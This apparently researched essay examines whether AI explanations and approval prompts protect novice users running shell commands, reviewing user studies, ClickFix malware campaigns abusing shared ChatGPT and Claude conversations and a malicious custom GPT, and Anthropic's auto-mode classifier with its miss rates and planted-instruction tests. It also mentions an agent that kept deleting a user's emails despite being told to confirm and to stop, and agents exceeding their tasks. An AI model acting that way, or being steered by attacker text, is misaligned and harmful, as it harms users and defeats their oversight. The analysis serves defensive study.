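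The participants most like beginners were the 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants read a plain-language description of each action, with no recommendation.

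Participants in one group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. When asked about actions that went too far, the first group approved 40 per cent, the second 46 per cent and the third 67 per cent.

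These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the most popular of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. In the first group, 88 per cent approved it. Without it, the approval rates would be about 32, 40 and 61 per cent. The closest match to a deletion command was a request to delete an old work timesheet permanently. It was approved by 12 of 34 people in the first group and by 17 of the 29 in the third group who saw the question.

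The third group's results are harder to interpret because participants saw a question only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and because Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended. Still, they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant tried to act, and then they usually allowed the action. Having a model screen the actions first didn't make the second group noticeably more careful either, though Yan hadn't designed the referrals as warnings.

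Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. That is enough time to read a sentence about a timesheet, but probably not to work out a line of bash.

### Prompts that people stop reading

A question that slows the user down works only while the user still reads it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of code written by AI agents through 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22 per cent less effort into comments on individual lines. Over the same period, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

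The reviewers may have learned that agents' code was usually good enough, in which case some of the extra trust was justified. The data come from ordinary work, so we can't tell from them how many of the additional approvals were mistakes. Beginners could also become more trusting, but with less justification. If the first twenty commands they check cause no trouble, they may stop reading the answers, even though they still can't tell a good one from a bad one.

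People seem to start allowing every command sooner when the permission prompts tell them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm, but they do suggest that people who get many such prompts end up allowing everything.

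People can also become less careful because they believe they have another safeguard. In a study of programmers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who watched an agent's output and interrupted when necessary read its approval requests less closely. That may be sensible for a programmer who can spot trouble in the output, but a beginner who used a second model in the same way would be relying on a safeguard they can't judge.

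Research on older kinds of warning suggests the same. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted consent requests without much thought when the requests resembled familiar ones, and in which the effect of a security warning depended heavily on its design. If most of an explainer's warnings were false alarms, as in the calculation for CARE's judge, a beginner who had clicked past fifteen would have little reason to stop at the sixteenth. Beginners are more likely to read a warning that appears rarely and names the files at risk.

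### A security chatbot in daily use

Most of these experiments used invented situations, but Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh had people ask a chatbot their own security questions. In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, which they presented at a 2025 workshop on usable security, 51 participants installed a browser extension that sent their questions to GPT-4. For ten days, the participants asked at least two questions a day and rated the answers in the evening. Fifteen of the participants had worked in or studied a computer-related field.

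For 19 participants, the extension added a request to every question. It told GPT-4 that the user was not a technical expert and asked it to explain the risks of ignoring its advice. The other 32 got GPT-4's ordinary answers. The results cover 1,045 answers:

| Participants' ratings | Ordinary answers | Answers that stressed the risks |
|---|---|---|
| How well they understood the answer, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.71 |
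| Had followed the advice | 40% | 51% |
| Had followed it or probably would | 67% | 81% |

Both groups felt they understood the answers almost completely, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The difference in following the advice is larger, but less certain than it looks, because the researchers' statistical tests treated every answer as separate evidence even though each person rated about 20. A few especially obliging participants could therefore have shifted the result. The participants also reported their own behaviour, and some had made up questions to meet the daily quota.

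The study doesn't measure over-trust, because the researchers reviewed the chatbot's answers and found them highly accurate, so following them was appropriate reliance. Participants didn't rate accuracy because the researchers thought most of them lacked the expertise. Prakash and colleagues found more faults in GPT-4's answers to security questions, though they used different questions. If some of the chatbot's advice had been wrong, stressing the risks of ignoring it might have led people to follow the wrong advice too.

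In one published example of this danger, a participant asked how to clear the cache, or temporary data, from an iPhone. For apps other than the Safari browser, the ordinary answer suggested looking for an option in the app's settings. The version that stressed the risks suggested "offloading" or deleting the app, and warned of slow performance and security problems if the user did nothing. It didn't warn that deleting an app could destroy data stored only on the phone. The participant would have been much more likely to follow this second answer.

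The added request covered only the danger of doing nothing, but a beginner with a shell command mainly needs to know the danger of running it. Asking an explainer "What could I lose if I run this?" may lead to more caution than "Why should I run this?", but Duesterwald and colleagues didn't test such questions.

Their results show that people act on what a chatbot tells them about their own devices, and that a small change in the request can affect how often they do. But the participants' ratings, like those by RACONTEUR's students, can't show whether a beginner would notice a wrong explanation.

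### Whether the results apply to shell commands

Beginners asking about a command will probably do worse than the people in these experiments. Anyone could have compared the two population figures in Theta's answer or recognised a private message, but a beginner can't check an explanation of a command that easily. Beginners also want the command to work, because they are usually trying to fix a broken program or a stalled installation, and security is a distraction from that.

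The experiments also contained far more bad answers and requests than most people meet. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were bad. People who meet a mistake every few minutes have reason to stay alert. A beginner with a good explainer and mostly harmless commands might go for months without seeing a mistake, and would then be less prepared for one. None of the experiments tested whether people are more easily persuaded when a second model appears to confirm the first, though they might be.

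The best reason for optimism is that a beginner can always decide not to run the command. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues doubted a model's answer, they had to find a better one, and usually failed. Someone who doubts a command can avoid the damage without knowing the right command. An explanation that accurately conveyed the model's uncertainty could therefore prevent harm, even though such explanations didn't improve the participants' exam answers.

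People may also take more care when their own files are at stake. Participants in the quizzes received a fixed payment and lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT. They checked sources 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment. The researcher's presence may have caused the difference, but the result still suggests that how often people check depends on the setting.

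Higher stakes make beginners more careful only if they can see what is at risk. `git clean -fdx` becomes alarming once an explanation mentions that it can delete the passwords in `.env`. If the explanation describes the command as clearing away leftovers, nothing seems to be at risk, so beginners have no reason to stop.

Refusing a command has a downside too, since the computer stays broken. Participants in Yan's first two groups let the assistant carry out 94 and 97 per cent of the necessary actions, so they were not refusing by default. A beginner who turns down one command will probably ask the chatbot for another and face the same decision again.

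On balance, the experiments suggest that a fluent explanation will probably make beginners more willing to run both good and bad commands, while an accurate list of what a command will change, or a preview they can check themselves, should help them refuse the bad ones. The size of these effects is unknown, because the percentages come from other tasks and there is no sound way to convert them into a rate for shell commands.

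A direct test would be feasible. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment with part of the necessary design. The researchers told participants they were evaluating a new security chatbot, then studied how participants' actions changed when it gave bad advice on passwords, firewalls and disk encryption. However, the researchers also told participants to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice, so those who followed bad advice may have been following instructions.

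In an experiment on shell commands, the instructions would have to present refusing to run a command as a normal choice. Participants could work on a disposable computer containing files they had spent the first half-hour creating, so that they had something to lose. Some would see only the command, some the AI's verdict, and some a full explanation. The AI's answers would be wrong so rarely that participants would not expect an error. The researchers would count how many harmless and how many dangerous commands each group ran.

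## Reported cases in which beginners were misled

Security companies have reconstructed several attacks in which a command came from a page on a chatbot's own website, sometimes with an assurance that it was safe. None of the published accounts mentions a victim who asked a second model before running the command. They do show how false reassurance works on people risking their own computers, and where a beginner would have to ask to get an independent answer.

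### A search for disk space

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that collects passwords and other private data. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the investigators found a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS" rather than the phishing email or rigged installer they had expected.

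Two links near the top of the results opened conversations on the real sites of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page that anyone can open, and attackers had published these two. Huntress attributes their position to manipulated search rankings. But Howard Oakley, the Mac specialist who writes The Eclectic Light Company, repeated the search and found the ChatGPT page among Google's sponsored results, which suggests someone had paid to put it there.

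The user opened the ChatGPT page and found numbered steps, a command to paste, and assurances that the clean-up "does not touch your personal data" and "does not modify system settings". When Oakley followed the same route, the page also included instructions for opening the terminal and a description of what the command supposedly did. A beginner would therefore have read a false description of the command and a false assurance that it was safe before thinking to ask anyone about it.

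Once the user pressed Return, the attack went through these steps:

1. The command decoded a web address hidden in Base64, downloaded a script from it and ran the script.
2. The script asked for the "System Password", silently checked that the answer was correct, and saved it in a hidden file.
3. The script used the password with `sudo` to get administrator rights, then downloaded and installed the main program.
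4. The program copied saved browser passwords, the Mac's own password store and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to the attackers. It also replaced two wallet apps, if they were present, with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase.
5. A hidden script restarted the program within a second if it stopped, and a background service launched that script again whenever the Mac rebooted.

The user saw little more than a request for a password. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps, doesn't inspect commands that people paste into the terminal, so no warning appeared.

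Oakley points out several clues. Base64 hid the address, but the word `curl` was still readable in the command, and malware often uses `curl` to fetch its other parts. The password prompt read "System Password:" and displayed what the user typed, while the genuine macOS prompt reads "Password:" and hides the typing. Few beginners would know any of this. Even without seeing the script, an explainer could have helped before the password request appeared by pointing out that a command for freeing disk space has no obvious reason to download a program from a hidden address.

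Trying the command in a disposable environment might have been less informative. Huntress found that the malware checks for a virtual machine before it continues, so a trial in one could show nothing. The check evidently doesn't always work, since Oakley's virtual Mac became infected.

### Guides for installing AI tools

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar attack on people looking for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A Google ad led to a shared ChatGPT conversation laid out as an installation guide. According to Kaspersky, the attackers used carefully worded prompts to make ChatGPT write the guide, then deleted the earlier exchanges that would have looked suspicious. A line above the text identified it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user, but someone new to chatbots could easily miss what that meant.

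Huntress says its December case was not ClickFix, because nobody asked the victim to pass a fake check. Kaspersky calls the Atlas guide a variation of ClickFix, because the victim still pastes and runs the attacker's command. The purpose each command claimed to have matters more than the label. The Huntress command was presented as a clean-up, which makes downloading a program suspicious. The Atlas command was presented as an installation, which normally involves a download, so a model explaining it would have to judge it mainly by the address it downloaded from.

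Attackers used the same method with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in spring 2026. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one campaign from 8 April to 14 June. Google ads first took people to fake download pages on GitLab, a service that hosts code and websites. From 6 May, the ads led to shared conversations on claude.ai, so people could no longer recognize the attack from the web address.

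Some of these conversations posed as "Apple Support" guides, with instructions to open the terminal and paste a line that used `curl` and a Base64 address, much like the December command. The script it downloaded first looked for a Russian keyboard layout and stopped if it found one. Otherwise, it installed MacSync, which steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. Because of the keyboard check, one user's report that the command was harmless would be weak evidence that it was safe on another Mac.

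Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but its figures for the campaign's six waves add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", which count visits to a page whether or not the visitor ran the command. Only 626 of the hits were on Claude's shared conversations. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, an overview published in 2026, documents an infection through a shared conversation. A person searching for Claude on a Mac clicked a sponsored result, followed a fake Apple Support guide on claude.ai and lost passwords, login keys and Telegram sessions to MacSync.

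About 83 per cent of the hits involved lures for AI development tools, so many of the people who saw them were probably programmers. That may have made the trick easier, because programmers often install software by pasting a line into a terminal. Like beginners, they can't read a Base64 address without decoding it.

The campaign continued after public warnings. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) reported the shared Claude conversations on 12 May, and Trend Micro recorded a new wave from 21 May. After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic, the company banned the accounts responsible, disabled the conversations and began adding protections to the sharing feature.

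### A chatbot with only one answer

In September 2026, attackers went from publishing old conversations to building their own chatbot. ChatGPT lets users create *custom GPTs*, versions of the chatbot with their own name and instructions that other people can open on the ChatGPT site. The attackers called theirs "Plus 5.6", which looks like the name of an OpenAI model. A label attributed it to a "community builder", according to ETV Bharat's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT Custom GPTs In ClickFix Malware Attacks* (2026).

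The victims had searched Google for "chatgpt" and clicked a sponsored result. According to SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack*, the custom GPT responded to every prompt by claiming that the main site was having problems and offering a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, a free website builder, with a fake test to check that the visitor was human. To pass, the visitor had to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that let the attackers watch the screen, search the files and turn on the camera and microphone.

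The chatbot sent people to the page that displayed the command but never displayed it itself. Some of them may have trusted the page because ChatGPT appeared to have recommended it. If they had copied the command into a new conversation, the explainer could have examined it without that recommendation in its context.

*Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents connected with the Google Sites address, but confirmed a custom GPT as the starting point in only two. ETV Bharat gives the same figures, but its opening summary attributes all 40 infections to the fake GPTs. People in the other incidents may have reached the page in some other way, so 40 isn't a count of people misled by a chatbot.

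OpenAI removed the first custom GPT on 25 September. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* reports that a second appeared two days later. When Help Net Security checked, the second GPT was still online but no longer led to the fake test.

### Where to ask for a second opinion

In each of these attacks, people's trust in a well-known chatbot led them to trust text that an attacker had chosen. ChatGPT did write the Atlas guide, but only after the attackers had steered it. The real web address identified the company hosting the text, but not the people who had directed what it said.

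Asking again in the same place is therefore not an independent check. A beginner who asked "Plus 5.6" whether the backup site was safe would have received the same notice about it. Replies in a shared conversation are less fixed, but if the reader continues the conversation, the model will probably treat the attacker's text as the earlier part of the discussion. It would then be judging a command that it had apparently just recommended. None of these researchers tested how often a model reverses its recommendation in that situation.

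The attackers had to manipulate ChatGPT into writing the Atlas guide. A new conversation wouldn't contain their prompts, so even the same model might give a useful second opinion, although it may still repeat its own mistakes.

The beginner still has to reach a genuine new conversation. The September attackers bought ads on the word "chatgpt", so someone who searched for ChatGPT to check a suspicious command could have landed on the fake one. Opening the official app or typing the site's address avoids the search results. The beginner can also check that the page is a blank chat with the standard chatbot, not a custom GPT or an existing conversation.

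Pasting the command into the explainer is safer than giving it a link to the page. Microsoft (2026) describes a ClickFix campaign whose server examined each visitor's browser and showed the malicious instructions mainly to visitors who seemed to be using a real Mac. An explainer that opened the link might receive a harmless page and assess that instead. The beginner can add what they were trying to do, such as free disk space, but should leave out the page's assurances that the command is safe.

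### Kaspersky's case for asking a chatbot

Kaspersky's first advice to anyone who receives unexpected instructions to run a command is to close the page or delete the message, or to ask someone knowledgeable if the task seems important. Its second option is to paste the command into a chat with an AI model and ask what it does and whether it is dangerous. Kaspersky says ChatGPT "typically handles this task fairly well" and shows a screenshot in which ChatGPT warns that following the instructions is risky.

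The screenshot is encouraging because ChatGPT had also written the malicious guide, yet it gave the opposite advice when prompted differently. Kaspersky doesn't say whether its staff asked in a new conversation or continued the shared one, so the example isn't evidence that starting a new one made the difference.

Kaspersky's example is weak evidence that ChatGPT's explanations are reliable. The company sells security software and was giving practical advice, not reporting an experiment. It doesn't say how many commands it tried, or how often ChatGPT missed an attack or raised a false alarm. A line that downloads a script from a hidden address and runs it is also one of the easier dangers to recognise, so the result is little evidence of how well ChatGPT would catch accidents such as `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`.

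Legitimate installation commands, including Anthropic's, often have the same form as those in the fake guides, so an explainer that rejected every such command would also have raised false alarms about the real ones. A useful answer would give the address the script comes from and whether it belongs to the company whose software the user wants.

Advice from other security specialists has the same difficulty. Help Net Security tells readers that no legitimate website asks them to paste something into a terminal, but Anthropic's own installation guide contradicts this. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) quotes a narrower claim from Huntress, that no legitimate website asks people to paste a command to prove they are human. A beginner can apply that rule without an explainer. Trend Micro advises people to be suspicious of any installation that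 involves pasting a command, especially one with unreadable strings, and suggests going directly to the official product site instead of clicking an ad.

On balance, Kaspersky's advice is sound if the beginner treats the two verdicts differently. A warning about a command from an unfamiliar page is a good reason to stop, since the user can look for the official instructions instead, but a "safe" verdict is a weak reason to continue because attacks are more common on such pages. The order of Kaspersky's advice fits this, since it suggests asking a chatbot only after closing the page and finding a knowledgeable person.

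Reported cases can't be used to estimate the error rate, because they don't show how many attacks the explanations have prevented or contributed to. A beginner who asks a model about a malicious command, reads the warning and closes the page has no infection for Huntress to investigate. If the model wrongly labels the command safe and the beginner runs it, the infection may look like any other in the records unless an investigator checks the chat history.

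Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc versiuni false de ChatGPT și Claude pentru a fura parole* reports that the security company Any.Run identified 1,258 public analyses of attacks imitating AI tools between 15 April and 5 October 2026. At least 45 per cent involved asking the user to copy and run a command. The analyses were tests in isolated environments, not infected computers, so they show that attackers often use this method but not how often it succeeds.

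### Harmless commands that lead to false conclusions

A genuine chatbot answer can also mislead someone when no attacker is involved. The ChatGPT malware check that Oakley criticised in The Eclectic Light Company in 2026 contained a more worrying mistake than the useless output described earlier. ChatGPT offered this command to find malware that macOS had removed:

`log show --predicate 'eventMessage CONTAINS "remediat"' --last 365d`

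The command searches the Mac's activity log for messages containing "remediat", as in "remediation". ChatGPT told the user that if nothing appeared, the Mac had removed no malware in the past year. But the log doesn't go back that far. When Oakley checked two Macs on 10 March, complete records began on about 6 March, with only fragments from before then. The command could therefore print nothing on a Mac that had removed malware in January, and the owner would conclude that there had never been a problem.

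Another command was supposed to search "Apple's internal security logs" for the past 30 days. Oakley says no such logs exist, and the command searched the same general activity log. On one of his Macs it returned 1,505 entries, far too many for a beginner to interpret. ChatGPT then offered to verify that the Mac's security was "intact" by listing the components of Apple's malware scanner. Oakley couldn't see how the list would verify that.

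A second model could correctly call all of these commands safe without correcting the false conclusions. A beginner would have to ask a different question, such as "If this prints nothing, what can I conclude?" The second model might then point out that the log covers only a few days, or it might repeat the first model's mistake. Running `log show` without the filter would help, because the earliest dates suggest how far back the log goes, but the output can be enormous.

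Oakley argues that advice like this teaches people to paste commands they don't understand, which makes them easier to attack. He offers no measurements, but the December case fits his argument. Many Mac users have received genuine ChatGPT answers with numbered steps and a terminal command, so a malicious page in the same format would look familiar.

### Why accidents are harder to document

All the infections described here were deliberate attacks, and Oakley lost no data by following ChatGPT's advice. These cases don't show how often beginners delete files by accident after a second model explains a command badly. The 290 reports of agents damaging files, described earlier, include real losses, but a report that an agent deleted something doesn't establish that an explanation persuaded the user to allow it.

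To establish that an explanation led to damage, an investigator would need the command, the explainer's exact answer and a record of what the user's folder contained beforehand. The investigator would also need to know when the user asked for the explanation, since one requested after the damage can't have caused it. Few people are likely to keep all of this, particularly if the command deleted the folder.

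Published cases probably also over-represent attacks. Huntress learned of the December infection because the malware set off an alert. No alert goes off when someone runs `git clean -fdx` after an explainer described it as clearing away leftovers. The owner may not notice that the `.env` file is gone until a program needs a password that was stored in it.

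## Explanations and approvals in deployed coding tools

Some coding agents include a short explanation in their permission prompts, while others show little more than the command. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with a second model that approves or blocks commands itself.

### What the permission prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation gives an example of Claude Code's approval prompt for `npm test`, a command that tests a program. A short description, "Run the test suite", appears above the command, and a note that the user has to approve it appears below. The user can approve the command once, approve it and all later commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The example shows no risk level, so a prompt for deleting files could look much like this one.

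A beginner answering an approval prompt has to rely on a description written by the agent that proposed the command. That description may repeat any misunderstanding behind the command. In auto mode, Anthropic removes such descriptions before the second model sees the command, so that they can't lead that model to a bad decision.

Claude Code runs commands that it recognises as read-only, such as `ls`, without a prompt. These include `find`, unless it is used with the `-delete` option. In the mode that asks for approval, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` normally triggers a prompt every time. A prompt therefore means that Claude Code didn't recognise the command as harmless, but doesn't indicate how dangerous the command is.

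Cursor's prompt shows why the agent paused but not what the command does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. The tools do use more informative displays, such as a preview of the lines that will change, but for file edits. Cursor and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool let users approve a whole session in advance, which removes the prompts for individual commands.

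Yan notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines approval settings with fixed rules and a sandbox. Codex also has its own automatic review mode. Michael and Roesner, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and model decisions they could barely inspect.

### A request for an "Explain" button

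The Cursor user who asked for an "Explain" button could choose only "Run once", "Allow always" or "Skip". In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, the user describes having to stop work, look up each part of a long command and guess whether the whole command would do what they intended. Besides the breakdown described earlier, the user wanted Cursor to highlight risky patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and to offer a setting that explains every command in a session.

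An explanation could follow this detailed request closely and still mislead. For `git clean -fdx`, it could define the three flags, connect the command with the agent's attempt to repair the project, and describe success as a clean folder, without telling the user that the command would delete `.env`. The request mentions destructive options and the wrong directory as things that could go wrong, but doesn't ask which files would be affected or whether the user could recover them.

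Such a button would also need access to the conversation, which is missing from the separate chat recommended by someone who appears to work for Cursor. Another user replied that Cursor's new side chat made this workaround easier, but that a button would be quicker.

The user expected to rely on the agent more if its commands were easier to understand. In the experiments described earlier, explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so an "Explain" button could increase approvals without improving decisions. Listing the affected files would give the user something to check.

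### What a one-sentence explanation leaves out

*larpshell 0.2.3*, a small command-line tool, publishes the instructions it gives to the model that explains commands. The model receives only the command and must explain it in "a single simple sentence", in everyday language and without terms such as "standard output". It starts its answer with SAFE, UNSURE or DANGEROUS and adds a warning for the last two. For a SAFE command, it may give only the label and the explanation.

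One of the examples in the instructions is `cp file.txt backup.txt`, with this model answer: "SAFE: Makes a copy of file.txt named backup.txt in the current folder." The command is harmless if the folder has no backup.txt. If it does, `cp` normally replaces the old contents without asking. A fuller answer would be:

"This copies file.txt to backup.txt in the current folder. If backup.txt already exists, the copy will replace its contents. Run `ls` first to check."

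The second sentence could save someone's only backup, and the third tells a beginner how to check. The larpshell instructions classify `cp` as UNSURE when it overwrites a file, but the explainer gets no information about the folder, so it can't determine whether that will happen. The example for `mv old.txt new.txt`, which renames a file, has an UNSURE label and a warning about overwriting, though `cp` can overwrite an existing file in the same way.

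Other parts of the instructions encourage wrong verdicts. They tell the model to "Default to SAFE" and list `find` among the safe commands without mentioning `-delete`. A capable model might still recognise the deletion, since the instructions class irreversible data loss as DANGEROUS. They also class `passwd` without arguments as DANGEROUS, which would be a false alarm because the command normally just starts changing the user's own password.

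The warning about overwriting can be given in plain language, but the instructions leave no room for it once the model has chosen SAFE.

### How often people approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93 per cent. Users could approve this many without being careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want a different result, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approved.

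Many users skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command normally creates a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so tools shouldn't treat them as stable preferences.

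Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

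The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and they were probably better at reading commands than beginners. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is especially worrying because a beginner may face just as many prompts and understand fewer of them.

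Independent evidence supports this, although it is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The types included destructive commands, internet access and reading secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. People who check an agent's finished work carefully may therefore pay little attention to the commands it runs along the way.

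Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because those lines gave them something specific to check.

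People change how they supervise an agent over time. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its models. According to the summary of the findings in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step because they could recognise trouble as the agent worked. A beginner can turn on automatic approval just as easily, but won't know when to interrupt.

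### From asking the user to deciding for the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode in response to these habits. A second model, called the classifier, reviews shell commands that could have side effects and either lets them run or blocks them. If it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user doesn't have to understand the command and normally doesn't see an explanation of it before it runs.

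When Anthropic launched auto mode, it recommended using it in isolated environments and warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intention was ambiguous. On 14 August 2026, the company began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so it will reach people who have never used a terminal.

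According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier generally receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It can therefore compare a command with what the user asked for, which an explainer given only the command can't do. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions, so it may not have access to the contents of a script that came with the project. In the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, where the danger was in such files, Claude Code's classifier was one of five checkers that failed to prevent most of the harm.

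Its default rules address several of the commands that could mislead a beginner:

- The classifier blocks `git clean -fd` unless the user has clearly authorised it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. The documentation mentions new and modified files here, but not ignored ones such as `.env`.
- Claude Code treats `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` as a possible deletion of everything at the top of the file system. In a terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the software refuses the command if nobody answers. The documentation recommends the same `"${DIR:?}"` safeguard as ShellCheck.
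- The classifier blocks commands that download a script and run it at once. This would stop many ClickFix commands if an agent tried to run them, but also many legitimate installers.

Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone writes "don't delete anything", the classifier treats that as a reason to block deletions, even those its rules would normally allow. However, the limit can be lost because Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may remove the message, so a rule in the settings is more dependable.

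Such instructions may have no effect in other tools. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of auto mode, in which the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier's quick first check leaned towards blocking, and its slower second check reconsidered only the actions the first had flagged.

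| What Anthropic measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from staff sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised that got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from cases in which an agent was trying to help and went too far. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

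In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as agreement to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request sounds like permission, but it doesn't mention overwriting anything. Beginners may be especially exposed to this error because they often can't describe in detail what they want an agent to do.

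The experiment with professional testers produced better figures for auto mode, perhaps because the commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. They were therefore less likely to notice the dangers that auto mode had missed. Someone shown a preview of a command's effects might do better than someone reading one more prompt.

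Anthropic's other comparisons are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm. Anthropic also didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

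A test of planted instructions allows a rough comparison with Codex. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of these attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode. Without that review, 19.03 per cent succeeded, so Codex's check also prevented many attacks. The newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, which suggests that most of the difference between the companies' results came from the agents themselves. OpenAI has since updated its review system.

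Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far less favourable result for auto mode. In a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the system missed 81 per cent of the risky actions. This doesn't contradict the 89 per cent in the experiment with testers, because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous. Performance in ordinary use probably lies somewhere between the two results, but neither test shows where.

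### What the change means for beginners

Auto mode has a strong advantage for beginners who can't read a command, because permission prompts require a judgement they can't make. In one experiment, even professionals rarely stopped a dangerous command after fifty prompts, while the classifier's performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. A model that misses 11 or even 17 per cent of dangerous actions is a clear improvement for a beginner who would otherwise approve everything.

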